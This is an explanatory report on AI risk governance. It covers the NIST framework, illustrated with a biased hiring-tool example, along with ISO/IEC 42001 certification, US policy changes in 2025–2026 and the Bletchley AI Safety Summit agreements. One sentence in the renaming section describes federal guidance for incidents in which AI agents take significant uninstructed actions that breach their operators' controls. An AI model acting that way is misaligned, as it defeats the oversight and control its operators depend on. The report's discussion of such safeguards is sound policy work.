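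Suppose a company buys a tool that reads job applications and shortlists candidates for interview. In the first month 1,000 men and 500 women apply. The tool shortlists 300 of the men and 105 of the women.

The company does most of the work under Govern before the first job application arrives. It adds the tool to its inventory of AI systems, finds out which employment laws apply and makes a senior executive responsible for the decision to use the tool. It trains the recruiters who will use it. It also plans for a failure on the supplier's side and decides how it would take the tool out of service. Without these steps, a recruiter who noticed something odd in the shortlists might not know whom to report it to, or might have no one to report it to.

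Under Map, the company writes down what the tool is for and whom it could harm. The people most at risk are the applicants, who never use the tool. If it wrongly rejects someone, that person loses the chance of a job, and the company never learns that it missed a good employee. The staff also need to find out what data the supplier used to train the tool. If that data includes the company's earlier hiring decisions, the tool may reproduce the preferences of the managers who made them. The supplier may have tested the tool for a different kind of job, or may not disclose how it tested it. NIST lists both situations among the difficulties of measuring risk.

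During Map, the company also records its risk tolerance, in this case how large a difference between men and women it will accept. It is much better to set this limit before the results are in, because afterwards the company will be tempted to choose one that the tool already meets. After recording the limit, the company makes a first decision on whether to go ahead.

Under Measure, the organization calculates the tool's shortlisting rates, which are 30% for men and 21% for women. The gap is 9 percentage points, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70.

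To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the company calculates its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary from one group of applicants to another:

√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 1,000 + 0.21 × 0.79 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 points.

The 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, is about 4.4 to 13.6 points. It does not include zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

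The usual US test for such a ratio is the four-fifths rule, which federal enforcement agencies adopted in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. They generally regarded a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The tool's ratio of 0.70 is below that threshold, and would have reached 0.80 if the tool had shortlisted 120 women instead of 105. However, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.58 to 0.85, so one month of applicants is not enough to tell whether the tool would stay below 0.80 in the long run.

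The rule is a rough guide, and falling below it does not by itself break the law. Under the guidelines, smaller differences could count against an employer if they were significant, and larger ones could be discounted if the numbers were small. The rule has also mattered less in practice since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the law on disparate impact, which concerns practices that put a group at a disadvantage even if nobody intends it. But an executive order cannot repeal Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, so applicants themselves can still sue employers over such practices. An employer can defend itself by showing that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.

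The ratio also doesn't show what caused the difference. Fewer of the women may have had the required experience, or the tool may have rejected qualified women more often than equally qualified men, which would be a much more serious fault. To find out, the company could have recruiters assess a sample of applications without seeing the tool's scores, then compare the tool's rejection rates for the men and the women they judged qualified. This fits NIST's advice to look at error rates and break results down by group.

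NIST also recommends comparing a system with the human work it replaces, though it admits that this is hard to do systematically. If the company's recruiters used to shortlist 30% of men and 18% of women, a ratio of 0.60, the tool would be an improvement but would still need to be improved further.

Under Manage, the company decides how to respond to the risks it has found. Suppose tests show that the tool marks applicants down for gaps in employment, and that more women than men have such gaps because they took time off to raise children. The company could mitigate the risk by having the supplier remove that factor and then retesting the tool. It could avoid the risk by going back to human shortlisting. It could transfer the risk through a contract in which the supplier pays for any successful lawsuit, although this would protect the company's finances without helping the applicants. Or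 it could accept the risk, record its reasons and keep using the tool.

Whatever it chooses, staff keep checking the rates afterwards, because next month's applicants or an update from the supplier could change them. Applicants also need a way to appeal.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Two companies with these results could make opposite decisions and both be applying the framework. A company that had set a minimum ratio of 0.80 would suspend the tool, while one that had set 0.65 would keep using it. Each would have measured the difference, compared it with a limit fixed in advance and documented its decision. A court might still take a different view of the second company.

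The choice of measure matters as much as the threshold. A third company might accept any gap below 10 percentage points, and the tool would pass because its gap is 9 points. A limit on the gap is also easier to meet when few people are shortlisted. If the tool shortlisted 3% of men and 2.1% of women, the ratio would still be 0.70, but the gap would be only 0.9 points.

NIST says organisations should follow the laws, regulations and guidelines that already set risk limits in their industry, and define a "reasonable" risk tolerance where there are none. If severe harm is already happening or a catastrophic risk is present, they should safely stop developing and deploying the system until they can manage the risk. But each organisation judges for itself whether its tolerance is reasonable and whether the harm or risk is serious enough to stop.

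NIST has good reasons not to set a fixed national threshold for acceptable risk. It argues that acceptable risk depends heavily on the application and changes over time as policies and norms do. For example, a rate of missed cases that is tolerable in a spam filter would be indefensible in cancer screening. Experts also disagree on how to measure many of the risks reliably, and NIST warns that people can oversimplify or game the existing measures. A fixed threshold might encourage companies to adjust a tool until it just passed. Trade-offs, such as between privacy and accuracy, are also partly questions of values, over which a measurement agency has no special authority.

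The objection to letting organisations set their own risk limits is that they usually profit from the system, while other people bear much of the risk. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal about the most capable models, complains that companies decide for themselves "which models are dangerous" and how much protection is enough. It would have NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies draw up a common scale of hazards within six months, modelled on the categories used for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used for laboratories. Each level would require certain safeguards, and independent examiners inside the companies would check them.

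This objection is strongest for dangers such as engineered pathogens, where one company's mistake could harm people who never dealt with it. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable in some contexts where nobody has worked out how to specify a tolerance. The objection is weaker for ordinary business software, because a common scale would have to cover thousands of uses. In hiring, a regulator or a large customer could compromise by requiring companies to publish their measure, their limit and their reasons before testing. Outsiders could then criticise a minimum of 0.65 that would otherwise stay in an internal file.

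NIST states that using the framework will not by itself create the accountability, culture or incentives that risk management needs, and that these depend on commitment from senior management. Organizations can also face outside pressure to manage risk, for instance from state laws that refer to the framework.

### Profiles for generative AI and critical infrastructure

A profile adapts the general framework to a technology, an industry or a particular use. The home page of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* lists two examples.

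NIST's generative AI profile, published on 26 July 2024, covers systems that produce text, images and other content. The profile lists twelve risks that these systems create or make worse. They include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and "confabulation", NIST's term for confidently stated falsehoods. The list also includes leaks of personal data, breaches of intellectual property, abusive imagery and harm to the integrity of information. Other risks come from how people work with the system, including relying on it too much, and from parts supplied by others, such as a model or dataset whose origins the developer cannot trace.

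For these risks, the profile suggests just over 200 actions and links them to the framework's subcategories, which makes it considerably easier to use than the framework alone. For example, if the shortlisting tool used a language model to summarise applications, the profile would lead the company to check whether the summaries invented qualifications or left out real ones. Comparing shortlisting rates for men and women could easily miss such errors, because they might affect both groups equally. But the actions are suggestions, and the organisation still decides how many invented qualifications are acceptable.

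On 7 April 2026 NIST released a concept note, or plan, for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water services. The profile is meant to guide operators towards specific risk management practices to consider when they use AI. A common limit might be more feasible here than in the general framework, since operators in one industry face similar dangers and often already have safety rules.

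### How politics changed the text

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. NIST says the plan instructed it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework.

The existing documents treat climate change, misinformation and diversity very differently. The framework mentions the environment, the planet and sustainability, but does not name climate change. The generative AI profile contains most of the material on misinformation, under information integrity. Diversity is part of the framework's structure. The third category of the Govern function prioritises "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" when an organisation manages AI risks, and one of its two subcategories calls for a diverse team to inform decisions. The Map function also calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish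 a system's context.

NIST's practical reason for this in 2023 was that people with different backgrounds bring out one another's unstated assumptions, and so find problems that a uniform team would miss. In the hiring example, someone who had taken a career break might well have asked about employment gaps before the tool rejected anyone. A revision could keep some of that benefit by asking for varied expertise and experience without mentioning demographics.

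The instruction does not mention fairness, bias or discrimination, so NIST could carry it out and still ask the company to compare its shortlisting rates. The other subcategory under the diversity heading is about defining people's roles in overseeing AI systems, which has nothing to do with workforce diversity. Deleting the whole category would remove that provision too, unless NIST moved it elsewhere.

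In January 2025, the framework page from NIST (2025) listed among its related resources a US State Department profile on AI and human rights, written for governments, companies and civil society. By June 2026, the page no longer listed the profile.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the White House as saying that the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities".

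The order renames AI "Super Intelligence" but keeps its legal meaning. Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, an analysis by a Washington law firm, explains that the order uses the 2020 Act's definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Existing laws, regulations and contracts do not change. The president's science adviser was to propose a new statutory definition. Dickey (2026), in *AI by any other name?*, reports a 60-day deadline, which fell in late November.

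For now, the hiring tool is a "super intelligence" in federal usage, even if it does little more than score applications. The AI industry usually writes the term as one word and uses it to mean an intellect that surpasses people in virtually every field. A reader who knows only that meaning could badly misjudge what a federal document covers.

Federal agencies have already published guidance in the new vocabulary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) contains ten voluntary practices for dealing with incidents in which AI agents take significant, uninstructed actions that breach their operators' controls. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) wrote it with NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, whose name now includes the term. The document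 is primarily for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, a much smaller group than the order's definition would suggest. In November NIST (2026) also issued a draft report on attacks against "SI systems", but kept "machine learning" in the title.

Usage remains mixed. Giella found both terms on the websites of the State and Energy Departments, and reports that California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". Dickey sees the practical problem as managing two vocabularies that may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in others. A company could state in its contracts and policies that the two terms mean the same thing, and cite NIST's documents by version number as well as title.

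In an announcement dated 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) presents a draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 as the successor to the AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 and asks for public comment. The accompanying diagram names the same four functions as version 1.0: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. In 2023, NIST promised a formal review by 2028 and said it would change the first digit of the version number only for major revisions, so the move from 1.0 to 2.0 indicates a major revision as well as a change in terminology.

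## What do international technical standards require, and what does a certificate prove?

An organisation that wants outside confirmation of how it manages AI can seek certification against the standard ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate does not rate the behaviour of any AI model.

### How ISO and IEC make a standard

ISO and IEC's general AI standards come from a joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. According to its ISO page, the committee was created in 2017 and its secretariat is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). The members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in the United Kingdom and DIN in Germany. Each body chooses either to participate, which brings a duty to vote, or only to observe. An archived ISO page lists 31 participating and 16 observing members in December 2020.

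Companies have no vote of their own, but they can influence a standard. National bodies can appoint company experts to the working groups that write the drafts, and companies can join the national committees that help each body decide how to vote.

The procedure follows the *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026). According to an ISO circular (2026), this edition gives ISO and IEC a single set of rules from 5 October 2026.

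| Stage | What happens | Time for comments or votes | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or another eligible organisation proposes a standard | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens the ballot | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour, and at least five of them supply experts (four in small committees) |
| Preparation | A working group writes a draft | No fixed period | Consensus in the group |
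| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft | 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus, as judged by the chair |
| Enquiry | Every national body may vote, including those outside the committee | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes are in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes are against |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks | The same as for enquiry |
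| Publication | ISO and IEC correct errors and publish | 6 weeks | None |

Consensus here means that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue. It does not require unanimity, and an objector has no veto. The committee can skip the approval vote if the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes.

A draft can meet one voting condition and fail the other. Suppose 30 participating members vote on an enquiry draft, 22 for and 8 against. The draft has the support of 73% of them, which is more than two-thirds, but it fails because 27% of the votes, more than a quarter, are negative. Countries that took no part in the drafting can decide the result. If ten national bodies from outside the committee also vote in favour, the negative share falls to 20% (8 of 40) and the draft passes.

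The comment periods and ballots alone usually take 38 weeks. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, though a committee can get one extension of up to 12 months. Even small changes can take a long time. Work on an amendment to add generative AI terms to the vocabulary standard began in May 2024, according to DIN's *Information technology*. Voting on the draft closed 18 months later, on 18 November 2025, according to *ISO/IEC 22989:2022/DAmd 1* from ISS, the Serbian standards body. By then ChatGPT had been available for almost three years. The ICC accepts that standards work often moves more slowly than the technology, but argues that it can respond faster than regulation.

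### NIST's zero drafts

NIST is trying to shorten the formal process by doing much of the drafting beforehand. In its "zero drafts" pilot project, it asks the public which topics need a standard and publishes a concept paper on each topic it selects. It then writes a draft, revises it in response to comments and submits it to a standards body as a proposal. NIST also wants contributions from people who do not usually work on standards. Anyone can comment by email, so a hospital or a charity can contribute without joining a national committee.

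The pilot covers two topics: public documentation of models and datasets, and the testing and evaluation of AI systems. NIST released a full draft on the first in July 2026, including lists of the information that developers should or could provide, and invited comments until 16 September. On the second, NIST has published an outline of a draft that will help organisations plan their tests but will not focus on specific test methods.

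A thorough first draft could save months of preparation, but if NIST took it to ISO and IEC, an eligible organisation, most likely ANSI, would have to propose it. ISO and IEC members would still have to comment and vote, and could rewrite much of it. NIST expects the drafts to change during formal standardisation. The project's web page dates from March 2025, 16 months before the first full draft, so NIST's own part of the work has not been especially quick either.

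### What each standard is for

| Standard | Function | Edition | Can an auditor certify an organisation against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Defines AI terms and concepts | 2022, with amendments in preparation | No, it is a vocabulary |
| ISO/IEC TR 24028 | Surveys threats to trustworthiness and ways to reduce them | 2020 | No, it is a technical report |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Explains how to manage AI risks | 2023 | No, it is guidance |
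| ISO/IEC 42001 | Sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation | First edition, December 2023 | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Explains how to assess an AI system's impact on people and society | First edition, May 2025 | No, it is guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Sets requirements for the bodies that certify against 42001 | First edition, July 2025 | No, it applies to the certifiers |

A supplier that claims to be "certified to ISO/IEC 23894" has therefore misunderstood the standard or is misleading its customers. The same is true of TR 24028, because under ISO and IEC's rules a technical report contains no requirements or even recommendations to conform to.

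The documents are meant to be used together. A company seeking certification against 42001 can use 23894 to design its risk process and 42005 to assess impacts, and it takes its definitions from 22989. Those definitions are still changing. DIN lists a second amendment to 22989, on which work began in October 2025.

Outside this family, IEEE 7000 (2021) describes a process for identifying the values of the people a system affects and turning those values into design requirements.

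### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

India has adopted the standard word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024). It requires an organisation to run an AI management system, which consists of the policies, responsibilities and processes through which the organisation controls how it develops, provides or uses AI. The duties are in clauses 4 to 10:

- **Context (clause 4):** The organisation works out its role, for example as a developer or a user of AI, and what the people and bodies concerned require of it. It writes down which activities the management system covers.
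- **Leadership (clause 5):** Top management sets an AI policy, provides resources and assigns responsibility.
- **Planning (clause 6):** The organisation decides which risks are acceptable and how it will assess and treat them. It also defines a process for assessing the consequences of its systems for individuals and society.
- **Support (clause 7):** The organisation makes sure that staff are competent and know the policy, and it keeps its documents in order.
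- **Operation (clause 8):** The organisation carries out the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when someone proposes a significant change. It also controls relevant products and services from suppliers.
- **Performance evaluation (clause 9):** The organisation monitors the management system and audits it internally, and top management reviews it.
- **Improvement (clause 10):** When something does not meet a requirement, the organisation corrects it, looks for the cause and checks whether the correction worked.

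ISO's management standards for quality, information security and privacy have the same structure. A company that already follows one of them can extend its existing system instead of building a second one.

An annex lists 38 controls, or measures for dealing with risk. They cover policies, staff responsibilities, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for outsiders, the use of AI, and relations with suppliers and customers. One control is a process for recording where data came from, another is keeping event logs at least while the system is in use, and a third is a way for people to report concerns about the organisation's role. The accompanying guidance recommends letting staff report confidentially or anonymously and protecting them from reprisals.

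An organisation can justify leaving out any of the 38 controls if its risk assessment shows no need for it and no external rule requires it. The organisation decides which measures its risks call for, then compares them with the annex to check that it has not missed anything. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for each inclusion and exclusion. Two certified companies may therefore have quite different controls, and the statement of applicability is often more informative than the certificate.

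The standard also leaves each organisation to set its own limits. One control requires the organisation to define how it will verify and validate an AI system, but the standard sets no minimum accuracy or maximum difference between groups of people. A worldwide limit would have been hard to negotiate. Lewis and colleagues argued in 2020 that differing value systems around the world would hinder any standard that needed consensus on moral questions.

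### How an audit works

The IEC (2025) classes certification as a third-party activity, which means that the certifier is independent of the organisation it assesses. The organisation does, however, choose the certifier and pay for the audit. The process follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems:

1. In the stage 1 audit, the auditor reads the main documents, including the scope and the statement of applicability, and judges whether the organisation is ready.
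2. In the stage 2 audit, the auditor interviews staff and examines a sample of records to see whether people follow the procedures.
3. The organisation corrects any serious failings, and produces a plan for correcting minor ones. Someone at the certifier who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate.
4. The auditor returns at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit.
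5. The certificate lasts three years, and the organisation needs a recertification audit to renew it.

ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, such as what auditors need to know. *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, explains that a new certification market needs its own competence criteria. Quinn (2025) reports that the standard is designed to avoid a "wild west" of unchecked vendors. BSI also sells certification, so it benefits from rules that keep out less careful competitors. But the concern is reasonable, because an experienced auditor of information security may not recognise a poor assessment of how a hiring tool affects applicants.

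ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for certifiers, came out in July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, so certificates issued before then were based on the general rules alone. ISO (2025) also intends 42006 for accreditation bodies, which assess the certifiers. A customer can ask whether an accreditation body has approved the certifier for 42001 audits.

### A company certifies one product line

Suppose the supplier of the hiring tool in the earlier example also sells a chatbot that answers applicants' questions. The supplier seeks certification for the hiring tool only, which the standard allows.

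The supplier decides that the tool's shortlisting rate for women must be at least 0.65 times its rate for men. Its tests give a ratio of 0.70, and its managers approve the remaining risk. The supplier adopts 37 of the 38 controls. It leaves out the one on giving outsiders a way to report harm, reasoning that applicants deal with employers, not the supplier.

In stage 2, the auditor chooses three significant updates from the past year and asks for their impact assessments. One is missing. The supplier finds that the engineer responsible did not know about the requirement. The supplier then carries out the assessment and adds it to the checklist for future releases. The auditor accepts the correction, and the certifier issues the certificate.

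The auditor has read the supplier's test results but has not tested the tool. The auditor could ask whether the 0.65 limit takes account of employment law, since the AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. They could also challenge the missing control, because a rejected applicant may have good reason to contact the supplier. But the standard sets no ratio for them to apply.

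An employer is now thinking of buying both products.

| What the employer might conclude | Does the certificate support it? |
|---|---|
| The supplier has a process for assessing how the hiring tool affects people | Yes |
| The supplier's staff always follow that process | No, one of the three assessments that the auditor asked for was missing, though the supplier has since corrected this |
| The supplier has adopted all 38 controls | No, and the statement of applicability shows that it left one out |
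| The hiring tool passes the four-fifths rule | No, and the supplier's own tests show that it falls below 0.80 |
| The hiring tool works as it did during the audit | No, because the supplier may have updated it since |
| The supplier manages the chatbot in the same way | No, the chatbot is outside the scope |
| The hiring tool complies with the EU's AI Act | No, the Act has its own requirements and harmonised standards |

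If the supplier advertises itself only as "ISO/IEC 42001 certified", the employer could easily assume the certificate covers the chatbot. The scope also affects what the certificate shows about the supplier's leadership. When a management system covers only part of a company, "top management" in the standard means the people who run that part. The head of the hiring-tool division may have approved the AI policy, and the company's chief executive may never have read it.

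The employer should therefore ask for the exact scope, the statement of applicability and the test results. The standard requires the supplier to make the necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so the supplier can sometimes refuse. The employer can prevent this by making disclosure a condition of the contract.

Certifying a supplier's management system still has some advantages over rating its product. Each update could make a rating out of date, whereas a supplier with a working management system should reassess the tool whenever it plans a significant change. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* presents the standard as a practical way to manage risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". Those details matter to the employer, though, because they determine who gets an interview.

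### Who writes the standards, and who can read them?

Critics object that large companies have too much influence over AI standards, partly because they can afford to send specialists to meetings for years. As safeguards, ISO and IEC rules give each country one vote, whatever the size of its companies, and require national bodies to take account of all relevant interests at home. Experts in working groups act in a personal capacity, and committees must respond to every comment. The ICC adds that businesses bring expertise and practical experience to the drafting.

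These rules make it hard for one company to force a text through, but they do less to control what goes into the first draft. Experts who act in a personal capacity may still be influenced by their employers. Commercial influence is probably greatest over what a standard leaves out, since other participants may not notice that a requirement was never proposed.

Another complaint is that people have to pay to read the standards. ISO (2025) charges 181 Swiss francs for the standard on impact assessment and 159 for the one on certifiers. ISO says sales help pay for developing and maintaining standards, and so keep the process from depending on outside funders. It also offers free samples, but these usually stop before the requirements. The price is trivial for a company already paying auditors, but it matters more to a rejected applicant or a local journalist who wants to know what a certified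 supplier had to do. The objection is stronger when a law relies on a standard, because people then have to pay to read part of what the law expects.

Civil society groups take part, but in small numbers. ISO lists 29 outside organisations with formal links to the AI committee. They include Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, but most of the others are industry associations, technical bodies or intergovernmental organisations. None of the 29 can vote, but Consumers International and the trade union confederation can send experts to working groups and propose new standards. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law can take part only in a particular working group.

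ISO and IEC reply that committees should treat these organisations' comments the same way as national bodies' comments. ISO's consumer guide also points to the enquiry stage, when national bodies circulate the draft to "the widest possible range of national stakeholders" and base their votes on the comments. A charity may well achieve more this way than through an international organisation without a vote. But it depends on its national body to seek its views, and it must still find someone with the time and knowledge to follow a draft for up to three years.

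## What was agreed at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park?

At the first AI Safety Summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed in the Bletchley Declaration to cooperate on understanding the risks of the most capable AI models. A smaller group of governments and companies agreed to test those models together. The British government, as host, also commissioned a scientific report and launched an institute to carry out tests. None of these agreements is legally binding. The declaration came less than two months after formal talks on the summit began, whereas an ISO/IEC standard can take three years.

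### Why the UK called the summit

A week before the summit, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, argued that only the companies building AI were testing its safety, while also competing to produce the best models first (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak, 2023). In his view, only governments could properly assess the risks to national security, and they did not yet agree on what the risks were. He did not want to "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand. Hello Rayo's *Sunak hails 'historic' AI agreement at Bletchley summit* (2023) reports that he said at the end of the summit that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary, but that for now it was better to move quickly without laws.

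Sunak invited China, arguing that a serious strategy had to engage every leading AI power. Rappler reported that some members of his party criticised the invitation.

The UK government had published five objectives on 4 September:

1. a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action
2. a process for continuing international collaboration
3. measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer
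4. areas for joint safety research, including how to evaluate models and develop new standards
5. a demonstration of how safe AI could do good around the world.

The summit focused on misuse and loss of control, and the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) left bias, misinformation and mass automation mainly to other international bodies and individual countries.

That document planned for around 100 participants, to keep the discussion small and focused. About 150 came, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), including government leaders, company executives, academics and members of civil society groups. The government also held four events beforehand with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, a trade association. But Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment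 AI safety testing* (2023) reported that executives of medium-sized technology companies complained they had no way to take part, and counted only three civil society representatives "at the summit table".

Different participants agreed to different texts, so it can be misleading to say that "the summit" agreed to something.

| Output | Date in 2023 | Who agreed to it or issued it | Operative words |
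|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on emerging safety processes | 27 October | The UK government | "not suggesting or mandating" |
| Company safety policies | 27 October | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, each for itself | Vary by company |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November | 28 countries and the EU | "affirm", "encourage", "resolve" |
| Statement on safety testing | 2 November | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU; Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI | "recognised", "plan to" |
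| "State of the Science" report | 2 November | The countries represented at the summit; the UK commissioned it | "agreed to support" |
| UK AI Safety Institute | 2 November | The UK government | "has launched" |

### The Bletchley Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) has ten paragraphs. In the first, the governments "affirm" that AI should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", terms familiar from earlier principles. In the second, they list areas where people already encounter AI, such as housing, employment and justice, and call for AI to benefit everyone. In the third, on risks in everyday life, they "welcome" the recognition that fairness, transparency, privacy, human oversight and similar matters need attention. They also affirm "the necessity and urgency" of addressing these matters, but do not say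 who should do so or by when.

The definition of frontier AI in the fourth paragraph includes general-purpose models such as foundation models, which developers train on broad data so that people can adapt them to many tasks. It also includes "relevant specific narrow AI" with harmful capabilities. That could cover a model that only designs proteins, if someone could use it to make a toxin.

This definition is adequate for a diplomatic text but would make a poor legal rule. It sets no threshold, such as an amount of computing power or a test score, so a developer cannot use it to tell whether a particular model counts. If the frontier moves as models improve, an older model may also drop out of the category while remaining just as capable of causing harm.

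The governments name two sources of substantial risk, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system may do something other than what people want. They are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying disinformation. They see a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". They affirm that deepening their understanding of the risks "and of actions to address them" is especially urgent, but this does not commit them to taking those actions.

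In the fifth paragraph, the governments "resolve to work together" on the risks of AI in general. On frontier AI, they "resolve to intensify and sustain" their cooperation to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The words "as appropriate" let each government decide whether to act. The governments also agree that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, and may classify risks according to their own circumstances and laws. That wording was acceptable to both the UK, which did not want to legislate yet, and the EU, which was negotiating its AI Act.

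In the sixth paragraph of the Declaration, the governments say they want companies, civil society and academia to work with them. They also "welcome" policies that could help developing countries build their own AI capacity, but the Declaration includes no funding for this. Separately, the UK, Canada, the US, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million programme to work with innovators and institutions in Africa.

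The seventh paragraph is the most important for companies. The governments affirm that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing and evaluations. They also encourage all relevant actors to provide "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities. But no company was a party to the Declaration. A developer could also meet much of the request for transparency by publishing its plans without any test results.

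The eighth paragraph sets an agenda with two parts:

- **Shared evidence:** Governments will identify risks of common concern and build a scientific understanding of them, which they will keep up to date as capabilities increase.
- **National policies:** Governments will build "respective risk-based policies", collaborating "as appropriate". These include more transparency from developers, suitable evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing, and expertise within the public sector.

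The Bletchley Declaration refers to the countries' "respective" policies, meaning that each country makes its own, and the governments expressly recognise that their approaches may differ. The Declaration therefore lists shared topics without setting common rules.

In the last two paragraphs, the governments resolve to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to sustain a global dialogue, and they "look forward to meeting again in 2024". South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next in-person summit a year after Bletchley, according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023).

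The strongest verb in the Declaration is "resolve", which appears four times, always about cooperation, research or dialogue. The Declaration contains no budget, reporting duty or complaints procedure, and it sets no deadline, though it expresses the hope of meeting again. A government that agreed to the text could pass no AI law, test no models and do very little about the risks beyond sending a minister to the next summit, and it would still be hard to show that it had broken its word.

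The Bletchley Declaration's main value was diplomatic, because countries that compete over AI, including the US and China, accepted the same description of the dangers. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called it the first international statement on the nature of these risks. Rappler reported that Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, signed it. The 28 countries also included India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024.

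### The statement on safety testing

On the second day a smaller group discussed how to test new models. Its conclusions are in *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement the UK government issued as chair. The statement lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as participants, counting Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind separately. China is not listed, and Rappler reported that it was absent that day and did not put its name to the agreement. Axios described a testing agreement among 27 governments, including China, but the statement lists far fewer.

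The participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. They "acknowledged" that someone should rigorously assess new models both before and after deployment. The statement then divides the work:

- Developers have a responsibility to devise and carry out safety tests and to reduce the risks they find.
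- Governments "recognise their increasing role" in seeing that outsiders also evaluate frontier models developed in their countries.
- Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in their own ability to test models.
- Governments "will plan to" collaborate, share results with countries where a model will be available if they can do so safely, and work towards common testing methods. They intend to develop shared standards "in due course".

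The promise is only to plan, so a government could draw up a plan for a testing team, decide that it could not afford one, and still have kept to the statement. The statement also defines governments' role by where a company develops its model. Most of the companies were American, so the British government could not rely on this clause to examine their models and would need cooperation from the companies or the US government. However, the statement preserves governments' existing responsibility to protect their citizens, wherever a model was built.

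The companies promised less in the statement than official accounts of it suggest. It does not commit them to give a government a model before release, wait for test results or delay a launch if the results are bad. The UK government used stronger language in the chair's summary, which records an agreement to "state-led testing" before release and the companies' agreement to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next iteration of their models. A week later, the ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) called the result a "joint agreement" to test models before and after release.

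If one of the ten companies had tested its next model only internally before releasing it, it could have argued that it had met the responsibility the testing statement assigned to developers. Its position would have been weaker under the chair's summary, because internal tests are not independent. But it could have met the summary's promise of independent testing by hiring a private tester, and the word "appropriate" would have left room to argue about how much access the tester needed. Axios noted at the time that it was unclear which models governments would test, or when.

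Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister and a summit participant, said that voluntary promises "will not be meaningful without more accountability", as quoted in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. The chair's summary also records more ambitious ideas, including legal requirements, that participants left for later summits. Still, the statement gave governments a recognised role in work that companies had previously done mostly on their own.

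### The "State of the Science" report

The countries at the summit agreed to support the development of a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it, according to the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The government promised him a secretariat in its new AI Safety Institute.

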